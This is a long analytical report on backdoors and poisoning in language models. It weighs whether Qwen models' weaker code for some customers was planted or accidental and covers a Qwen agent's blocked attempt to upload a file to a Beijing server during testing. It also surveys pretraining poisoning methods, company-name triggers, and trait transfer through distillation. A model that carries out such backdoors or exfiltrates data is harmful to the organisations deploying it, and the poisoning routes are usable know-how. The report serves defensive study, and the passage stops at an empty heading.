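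Bladon and Bent (2026) trace models' geopolitical preferences to post-training. If they are right, post-training is the first place to look for the cause of a gap in how a model treats American and Chinese customers. But a saboteur inside the company would probably also work at that stage, so the finding helps locate the cause but doesn't show whether anyone intended the gap.

Interpretic AI has some evidence that censorship can be removed without retraining the whole model. The original Qwen3.8-27B gave censored answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions from the PNAS Nexus set, asked in Chinese. After what Interpretic calls a "targeted weight edit", it gave censored answers to 4. We would expect this result if the censorship was added late in training, but an edit can also suppress behaviour learned in pretraining. Interpretic has not published its method.

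Another clue comes from a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by taking a Llama model pretrained by Meta and training it further on R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports that this model showed largely the same biases as the full R1, often in a more extreme form. DeepSeek's pretraining text could have influenced the smaller model only through R1's answers. Few of those answers are likely to have been programs for Tibetan or Uyghur customers, so a planted rule limited to such programs might well not have carried over. A broad political attitude would have had many more chances to do so.

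This modestly supports the side-effect explanation. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model, and only DeepSeek knows exactly which answers it was trained on. The original Llama model might already have had some of the same biases, which anyone could check by running the same prompts on it.

Comparing results across prompt languages would better show whether the differences were planted or are side effects. SpeechMap, a public research project, found that the open-weight Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English and only patchily in Finnish. If the weak code is a side effect of the same training, the gap between customers should also be widest when the prompts are in Chinese. A saboteur who wanted to harm American contractors would make sure that the backdoor worked in English. Booz Allen's unpublished Mandarin results could help to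 distinguish the two explanations.

### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

In October 2026, a different Qwen model did something that looked far more like espionage than a badly written login page does. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026) describes how the model, running in a closed test environment, tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, argued that the incident undermined the belief that data can't leave a company that runs the model itself.

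Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that Cohere gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a task from a Microsoft security benchmark. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and runs it. The model looked through temporary files, the available programs and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a short test string to an address in Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's environment blocked the connection.

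Engineers who write detection rules offered one innocent explanation, that the model was testing a rule with harmless activity, as they do themselves. This doesn't fit very well, because the rule was meant to catch a download and the model attempted an upload. The other common explanation is that the model learned the habit in training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang had seen his own company's models pick up odd habits in training and found intent very hard to determine.

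These explanations are testable because the event had two parts, and each has its own probability:

P(upload to this address | task) = P(upload begins | task) × P(this address | upload has begun)

A backdoor built to send data to a particular server should make the last of these probabilities high, while a habit of completing network commands with whatever seems plausible should produce a variety of addresses. The security company Check Point tested this by replaying the moment in question 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). In each replay, the model received the recorded text up to the point where the address should come and continued from there.

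Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid and others apparently on the local network. Check Point also restarted the model from an earlier point, where it was checking which transfer programs the machine had, and found that swapping the order of two program names changed how often it went on to write a network command with curl. A model working towards a fixed destination would be unlikely to invent addresses that don't exist or to be affected by the order of two words.

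However, every replay began after the model had started to use a tool, so none of them measured how often the model would begin an upload unprompted. Cohere has the best evidence on that, having seen the behaviour less than once in 100,000 evaluation calls. When Cohere repeated the same prompt, the model only wrote the rule. If something in the prompt had been a reliable trigger, the upload should have happened again. Cohere's follow-up experiments had the same limitation as the replays, because they supplied part of the reasoning or the command and let the model finish it.

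The model's command contained a fixed string and none of the information the model had just collected about the machine. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, later checked the storage address, Alibaba's cloud reported that it did not exist, although it may have existed at the time of the test. Even a request without that information could reveal to whoever runs the server that a machine at a certain network address is using the model, but that is a small benefit for the risk of discovery.

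Vals AI, which evaluates models, has since searched its own records and found requests to an Alibaba address from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. The invented web addresses contained dates from a period when the newer models may have been in reinforcement learning, which would fit a habit picked up in a simulated workplace. In a separate experiment on the blog int8, an older Qwen model forced to complete a web address named OpenAI's servers about as often as Alibaba's, probably because it was repeating addresses common in its training text.

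A training habit is therefore a much more likely explanation. The incident also provides little evidence about backdoors that depend on the deployer, since Cohere did not vary who the model was working for. It is useful here as an example of method. Cohere published the recorded text and a script for repeating the experiment, so outsiders could check specific predictions within days. None of the three coding studies has had the same scrutiny.

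### The case for suspicion

A competent saboteur would want the evidence to look much as it does now, with ordinary flaws that are only somewhat more common for the target. The saboteur could blame the model's known political bias for any gap that testers found. The small differences and ordinary mistakes cited as signs of an accident are therefore equally consistent with a well-designed backdoor.

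States, or groups with similar skills, do work this way in traditional sabotage. Researchers analysing one piece of malware found rules for altering particular programs and a calculation routine to insert into them, instead of the code they expected for taking control of the machine. Fewer than ten files in a large collection from the same period matched two or more of the rules. The closest matches were specialised engineering programs from the mid-2000s, used for work such as crash tests and structural analysis.

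In Hirundo's test, the American defence contractor got weaker code than the Chinese one. This adds to the suspicion that the difference was planted, because a Chinese intelligence service would want that result and China's content rules do not obviously explain it.

But if a small gap is what both a clever saboteur and an accident would produce, its smallness is no evidence for either. How much a gap should raise suspicion depends on how often innocent models have one. Suppose, for illustration, that before any testing someone puts the chance of a planted backdoor in a particular model at 5%. Suppose also that a planted backdoor would produce a gap like Hirundo's 80% of the time, and that 20% of innocent models would show one too. After the gap turns up, the chance of a plant is

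(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If 80% of models with no planted backdoor have such gaps, the test leaves the probability that the gap was planted at 5%. Nobody has a good measurement of how common these gaps are in models without backdoors. Testing a dozen American and European models with the same pairs of customers would therefore be more useful for judging Qwen3-Coder's gap than testing Qwen3-Coder again.

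The gaps were also easy to find, which is hard to explain if someone planted them. "Defence contractor" in a system prompt is about the first thing a tester would try, and Hirundo needed only a few hundred apps. A saboteur careful enough to keep the flaws ordinary could also have used a trigger with two conditions, which testers would be less likely to set off. Hirundo may have caught a clumsy backdoor, since only those get caught, but then its result is not evidence of clever ones.

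### What could tell intent from accident

The developer's records would be the most direct evidence. Developers save copies of a model during training, and Alibaba could run the customer comparison on each copy to see when the gap appeared. If it appeared during training on political answers that contained no code, it would almost certainly be a side effect. If it appeared after a batch of coding examples, someone could search the batch for examples that paired American customers with flawed programs. Finding them would show that the difference was planted, but not by whom, since an outsider could have slipped them into data that Alibaba collected in good faith. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law already requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, but this does little to help American customers.

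Outsiders can reproduce part of this test when a developer publishes the pretrained model alongside the finished one. They can also test CrowdStrike's explanation directly by taking a model that writes equally good code for all customers, training it only on refusals and official answers about Chinese politics, and then asking it for code. If the model then wrote weaker code for Tibetans or Americans, that would show that political training can have this effect, but not that it did so in R1 or Qwen3-Coder. If several serious attempts produced no such difference, the case for a side effect of this kind would be weaker.

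Another clue is whether the rate of bad behaviour changes gradually or abruptly between similar deployers. Suppose a model wrote hackable apps 70% of the time for American defence contractors, 68% for British ones, 65% for Polish ones and 62% for Swiss ones. A loose association would produce a gradual decline like that. A drop from 70% for one named agency to 59% for every similar agency would be much harder to explain as a side effect. This test is not perfectly reliable, because backdoors trained on one name can also respond to similar names, as happened in the experiments with "James Bond".

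Testers can also count the errors that have nothing to do with security. If the model simply writes worse code overall for a certain customer, its programs should contain more mistakes of every kind, including ones that cause crashes or wrong results. A saboteur would want more security flaws in programs that otherwise work as well as before. R1's invalid program for the Tibetan institution looks like a general drop in quality, but it is a single example. A proper comparison would count security flaws and other errors for every customer.

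A flaw that only one attacker could use would be close to proof of planting. An example would be a program that accepts a secret key found nowhere in public, and that the model writes only for one agency. The flaws in Hirundo's apps were open to ready-made attacks from a public benchmark, so criminals or a rival state could have used them just as easily. This is only weak evidence against planting, because an exclusive flaw would incriminate whoever planted it, and a saboteur who valued deniability would accept a flaw that others could also use.

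### Why the deployer may be harmed either way

An attacker can use a flaw to break into the contractor's database whether the flaw was planted or is a side effect. If the model adds 500 flawed functions a year and attackers find and use one in a hundred, the contractor suffers five extra break-ins a year in either case. A saboteur who planted the flaws has the advantage of knowing where to look, but that advantage shrinks once a company publishes the finding that the model writes weaker code for defence contractors, because other attackers can read it too.

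The Qwen upload would also have exposed files whether or not anyone had planted the behaviour. If a habit from training leads an agent to send real files to an address it has made up, the files still leave the organisation. Whoever controls that address can read them, and if nobody does, someone might register it later. Wes therefore recommends not giving the model broad independent powers for now, while holding that the evidence shows an unsafe attempt but does not prove a backdoor.

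Intent matters more for decisions that go beyond the one model. If Alibaba had planted a flaw, its customers would have reason to distrust its other models, even those that had passed every test, and governments would have grounds to treat it as an attack. If the flaw were an accident, Alibaba would need to repair it, and other developers would need to check whether their own training had produced the same flaw.

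## Can poisoned web data backdoor a model trained from scratch?

An organisation that trusts none of the available models can train its own from scratch. The starting weights are random, so they contain no association between defence contractors and weak code, no backdoor planted by an earlier developer, and no side effects of earlier political training. Zhan and colleagues made a backdoor survive a customer's fine-tuning by preparing the weights before release, but here the attacker has no direct access to the weights. If the model later turns out to write worse code for some customers, the organisation can search its own saved copies of the model for the point where the gap appeared, which Alibaba's customers can't do.

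A model trained from scratch can't inherit a backdoor from another model's weights, but it can still learn one from poisoned training examples. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. No ministry has written that much, so a ministry training its own model will take most of the text from the web, probably from a public collection that somebody else has crawled and filtered. It will then have to trust millions of anonymous authors instead of another model's developer.

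### How an outsider gets text into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could do so. Many collections of captioned images were distributed as lists of web addresses, from which users downloaded the pictures themselves. Some addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could serve new pictures to later users. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with hundreds of millions each. The researchers bought a few such domains, served only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

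Wikipedia had a different weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and the snapshot software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could alter an article shortly before it was copied. Editors would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the altered version. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and into a median of 8.2% of the other language editions they studied, though bans and limits on editing would reduce these figures in practice.

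Six of the image collections now come with digital fingerprints, so users can reject files that differ from the originals. Pictures also change for innocent reasons, so this check can discard many harmless images. In one 2018 collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

For language models, a bigger change is that Wikipedia now matters less. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection. Altering 6.5% of those documents would affect about 0.004% of the collection. Almost everything else comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and passes through several filters before training.

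Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, where strangers can add text to other people's pages. They scanned about 182,000 archived pages, replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's filters. They posted nothing on live sites. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps them) × P(page passes the filters)

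= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. To reach 250 pages in the final collection, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which automated posting could manage. Most attempts would fail simply because the page has no comment section. The estimate may be too high, since it ignores defences against automated posting that don't show in a saved page, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for poisoning because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

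Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed odd material such as gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about products and companies. Poisoned text that reads like ordinary prose is therefore more likely to remain in the training data.

### Does the poison survive post-training?

Poisoned web data matters to a deployer only if its effect survives post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this on models trained from scratch. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave every model clean post-training for helpfulness and safety.

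The researchers tested four attacks separately. One made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared. Another made it repeat its own prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. A third was meant to make it answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The last had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or state a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

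Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while answers to other prompts looked normal. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did under a well-known handwritten attack. The planted preferences and false beliefs also lasted. But after safety training, the models poisoned to answer harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

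Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they had inserted theirs by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. Another possible reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which this backdoor has to undo, whereas nothing in ordinary post-training concerns random characters after a strange string.

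The researchers repeated only the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but not reliably at 0.0001%. The minimum for the other attacks is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% by altering Wikipedia alone, since it made up 4.3% of their training data. Wikipedia's share of newer collections is much smaller, so that route has largely closed.

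### Why a fixed number is worse than a percentage

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large training sets offer some protection. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about 100,000 novels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, but used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every size, scattered at random through the data. Including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

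The backdoor again made the model write gibberish after a fixed trigger. The researchers measured how unpredictable the text became when they added the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the output became noticeably incoherent. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack succeeded at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

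The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

of the training text. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. If the attacker had needed that percentage every time, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents instead of 250. At 0.1%, it would have required about 155,000, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens about 6 million. If the fixed number holds at that scale, which nobody has tested, 250 would still do.

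More clean text dilutes the poison, but Souly and colleagues think larger models roughly offset this by learning more from each example. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attacker, because clean text never contains the trigger followed by a normal continuation, which would contradict the poisoned examples.

This may not be true of a deployer's name. A large defence contractor appears in news reports, job advertisements and court filings, always followed by ordinary text. If the web contains 100,000 such mentions, 250 poisoned ones amount to 0.25% of that number, and a larger crawl would find more clean mentions. An attacker could avoid some of the clean mentions by using a narrower context, such as the name inside a Java package, but the number of poisoned documents needed might then depend on how often that context occurs in clean code. The experiments with rare strings can't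 show how much these clean uses matter.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor made models output gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach, and they did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples were spread through training. Their 250 poisoned documents were also much longer than a typical comment. Graf and colleagues used that number to estimate the cost of an attack, but the comments they tested averaged under 40 words, and nobody has shown that 250 of those would be enough.

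### A company's name as the trigger

An experiment in October 2026 came much closer to the contractor's case. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained from scratch three models with the Qwen3 design, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. In one version, the trigger was a strange string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. In the other, the trigger was any file path containing the company name "Anthropic". All the paths were invented.

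The second version is a deployer trigger, and the attacker planted it using only text in the pretraining data. After all post-training, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, compared with 10.5% for the strange string. The test paths had not appeared in the training text, so the model had learned to respond to the name rather than to particular folders. Ordinary shell tasks never triggered the backdoor, and the model's general abilities matched those of a clean model.

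The 92.7% is a generous measure. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. An agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts, independently each time, would score

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

The measure suits this payload because an attacker who needs to get in only once can wait for one attempt to work. Its results aren't comparable with the single-attempt success rates reported for most of the experiments described earlier.

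The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. Imitation conversations, in which a user mentions the trigger and an assistant replies with the command, achieved only 3.2% with the company's name. The successful version used ordinary technical documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying but leaves a false belief intact, and that the model can then act on this belief in a format that was absent from pretraining. Such documents are also harder for defenders to filter out because they have no unusual layout.

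Searching the training data for the trigger may fail in pretraining, as it did against Xue and colleagues' attack in fine-tuning. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. The poisoned text, which they generated by optimisation, made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it, but an attacker could use a similar method.

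An attack like that of Hu and colleagues would still be hard to carry out. Their 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents, which they placed directly in FineWeb, a finished collection, so the poison never had to get past a crawler or a filter. They tried as few as 2,500 documents, but only with the strange string. In that test, a single training run, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. Nobody has shown that a few hundred or a few thousand documents could tie a harmful command to a company's name. All three models read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this attack needs a fixed number or a fixed percentage of documents.

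Larger models were more vulnerable. With the company's name, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. If the trend continues, the large models that companies use would be at least as exposed. But Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they planted preferences between rival brands, such as Citroën over Renault. Before post-training, poisoning 0.1% of the training data shifted the preferences of all their models by about 20 percentage points. After post-training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept a shift of 7.4 points, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept 2.6.

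These results don't necessarily conflict. The brand preferences had no trigger, and the planted texts were questions and answers, closer to the imitation conversations that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that every kind of poison works better on larger models, especially since the largest model in either experiment had only 4 billion parameters.

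### State media as influence without a trigger

Governments already put a lot of text on the web, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other people copy the articles. A developer that blocked official sites would miss most of the matches.

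To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model extra pretraining on Chinese documents, followed by ordinary post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles answered more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The effect was also weaker in languages that share fewer characters with Chinese.

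Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models' answers were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5.

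The language of the question thus affects the answer somewhat as a trigger would, but nobody had to choose it as one, and anyone can see the difference by asking the same question in two languages. The commercial results alone don't prove that state media are the cause, because Chinese text may be more favourable to China for other reasons. The experiment with Llama 2 is better evidence of cause, but its articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining rather than spread thinly among billions of other pages.

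For an organisation that trains from scratch, this influence is hard to avoid. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb collections, where they make up as much as 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. A developer working in a small language can't simply discard that much text. This research shows that a state can shift a model's political answers through public text alone, and may already have done so without trying. None of it tested whether state media make a model write worse code for a government's adversaries.

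### Could web text teach a subtler kind of sabotage?

Running one memorised command is much simpler than writing varied, realistic flaws slightly more often for one customer. Researchers disagree about whether a model could learn the harder behaviour from pretraining data alone.

The case against is that a model can learn about a behaviour without adopting it, as when it learns from spy novels how a mole operates. Post-training largely determines the finished assistant's character. A saboteur also has to judge when to act and how to stay hidden. Teaching this would probably take many more poisoned examples than teaching a fixed reply, which would make the poison easier to find. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training fits this view.

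Poisoned pretraining data could still prepare a model for a later attack. Planted web pages might describe a fictional agent, whom the agent serves and how the agent deceives a certain ministry. A few harmless-looking examples in post-training could then lead the model to act as that character without naming it. Betley and colleagues' Terminator experiment makes this plausible, since their model filled in a character's goals from its earlier training. Filters and monitors built from the same pretrained model might also be easier to corrupt, though this is speculation. An experimenter could measure how much the preparation helps an attacker by giving a prepared and an unprepared model the same poisoned post-training and comparing how many examples each needs to acquire the backdoor. If an organisation trains its own model, the attacker would also need a way into its post-training data, which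 is far smaller than the web and easier to check.

On the other hand, pretraining already teaches a capable model what a defence ministry is, what SQL injection looks like and how people hide sabotage, so the poison would only have to link this knowledge to a cue. Prompting is weak evidence that this would work. One sentence in a prompt can make a model play a part with a hidden agenda, but only in that conversation, while poison has to create a lasting habit from a few pages among billions. The results of Hu and colleagues are better evidence. Documents that merely stated a rule changed what an agent did after clean post-training, so knowledge from pretraining can turn into action. But the agent only copied a fixed string, and the results don't show whether flaws tailored to each code base, or triggers that depend on meaning, would also survive post-training.

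Code may be an easier case than other complex behaviour, because pretraining on code already teaches a model to predict the rest of a file from its first lines. Schuster and colleagues' attack on chosen repositories relied on this, and did not require the model to represent sabotage or its victim. Poisoned public repositories might teach a model trained from scratch to continue a contractor's files in a similar way.

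It is harder to predict whether that habit would survive the training that turns the model into a coding assistant. The model practises writing good code during that training, which should weaken the habit, just as safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests. But if the training data leaves out the contractor's file headers, the habit might remain in files that have them. Teaching a model to repeat one flaw when a company's name appears therefore seems a modest step beyond published work. There is much less evidence that web text alone could teach a model to choose its flaws with care. Forethought lists a version of this as an open problem, asking whether harmless-looking data could train a model to insert a vulnerability only where a reviewer would be unlikely to notice it.

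## What else could carry a backdoor into a home-trained model?

Much of the text used to train new models now comes from older models. A ministry that has pretrained its own model from random weights still needs tens of thousands of good answers to turn it into an assistant. Its staff could write them, but asking a stronger model questions and saving its replies is far cheaper. Developers call this distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described it as routine. Google distils its larger Gemini models to make the cheaper Gemini Flash, and academics commonly distil commercial models for research.

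In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say this has involved billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They allege that DeepSeek used twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to generate training data for R1 and another model, and that Moonshot used 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3. The advisory is about stolen capabilities, not backdoors, but if the accusation is right, a company can train its own weights and still rely heavily on text from models it does not control.

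Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that distilled models are being used, or have been proposed, for Chinese surveillance, military and cyber operations. Distillation might carry a hidden behaviour from an American model to a Chinese security agency, or from a Chinese model to a Western ministry.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

One experiment showed that a model can pick up a trait from generated text that never mentions it, so filtering the text may not keep the trait out. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they asked this second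 model for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

A mathematical result explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards loving owls. Write d_T for the list of changes to its weights, and J for a table of how strongly each weight affects the model's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about J d_T. The student still has the original weights, so this change is the only difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One training step to reduce the difference moves the student's weights by

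d_S = η Jᵀ J d_T

where η is the step size. To see whether the two models moved in similar directions, multiply the two lists of changes entry by entry and add up the results:

d_S · d_T = η |J d_T|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher. If the teacher's change affects its answers to the number prompts, that step moves the student partly towards the owl-loving teacher's weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only this first step. After that, the student's weights differ from the starting point, and later steps may move in other directions.

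The argument no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different random weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's in countless ways unrelated to owls, and training reduces all of these differences together. The weight at a given position may also matter for grammar in one model and for arithmetic in the other, so the product need not be positive. A ministry that starts from fresh random weights should therefore be safe from this route, as long as the teacher is somebody else's model.

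Most experiments with numbers have found no transfer from one model family to another. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo, an unrelated open model, named the teacher's favourite animal no more often than before. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on the skill of counting letters from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron. The Nemotron student was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training, but reached 80.9% when taught the task directly.

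However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can sometimes pass from teacher to student even when the two are different models. They used small models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data. When teacher and student were the same model, the student showed a stronger preference than every control model in 97% of runs, and in those runs the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few gains were far larger, up to 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's number lists with random draws that had the same number frequencies, and in one model family 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer remained. Part of the signal is therefore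 how often each number occurs, which an unrelated model might also pick up.

### Can numbers carry a trigger?

Unlike a love of owls, a backdoor needs a trigger, so Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt announced a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued lists of numbers that contained neither names nor French. Students from the same base model, trained on these lists, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. The rate was 20.2% for names the teacher had not seen in training.

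This trigger depends on a fact about a person, so it is fairly similar to one based on the deployer's identity. But the transfer needed favourable conditions. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than its written replies. With the replies alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

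Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends to ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, and not when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, first found the same contrast. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully trained one 3%. With far more distinct examples, though, full training also passed on the preference, so a developer that distils millions of answers can't rely on it for protection.

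Nief and colleagues report a result that matters more to deployers than the dispute. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same system prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt. Nobody had designed the prompt as a trigger. If an organisation fine-tunes a model with its own name in the system prompt, the model might also acquire a trait that appears only under that name.

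The ministry's own earlier model looks like the safest teacher, but it is also the one that can share its starting weights with the student. Suppose the ministry pretrains a model once, makes several assistants from it, and has one of them write training data for the next. Anyone who tampers with the first assistant may then affect the second through text that would look normal to a reader.

### What generated text openly contains

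Using different starting weights does not protect a student model from what the teacher's text visibly contains. If the teacher writes database queries that are vulnerable to injection, students of any design trained on them will learn to do the same.

A deployer backdoor can pass into a new model through training data collected from a backdoored one, but this depends on whether the collection prompts identify the organisation. Suppose a contractor collects 20,000 code functions from a model with a backdoor that raises the share of flawed functions from 10% to 20% when the contractor's name appears. If the contractor uses its normal system prompt, which includes its name, about 4,000 of the functions will be flawed instead of 2,000, and the new model will learn the higher rate as normal. If the prompts are anonymous, the backdoor stays inactive and about 2,000 will be flawed.

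More diffuse traits can cross between model families even after heavy filtering. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers told Google's Gemma 3, the teacher model, to be brief and to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. It then answered general requests, such as converting a temperature. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns or that another model flagged as showing any sympathy for the target. They trained other models on 20,000 of the remaining answers and asked them to name favourites. A Llama model named Reagan 74% of the time and a Qwen model 96%, but a newer Gemma model only 6%. Models trained on clean answers never named him.

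Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that faint traces of meaning remain in the answers, and report that people and language models can often identify the teacher model's preference by reading the data. For example, the teacher that favoured the United Kingdom included "bin liners" in a list of things people forget to buy for a party. When Draganov and colleagues had another model reword everything, "bin liners" became "trash bags". Rewording weakened the effect but did not stop it. GPT-4.1 named Reagan about 60% of the time, down from about 80%.

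The researchers also built a conditional version, in which a pro-Reagan model reworded the questions and a pro-Catholic model answered them. These pairs made up half of a training set of 50,000 examples. The student models then favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect. The payload was a preference for a religion, and the researchers did not try to pass on a habit of writing weaker code.

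Unlike the 250-document attack on pretraining, the strength of this attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Slipping a few hundred answers into a large collection would therefore achieve little, so the danger comes from a model that writes most of the collection.

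### Suppliers of examples and ratings

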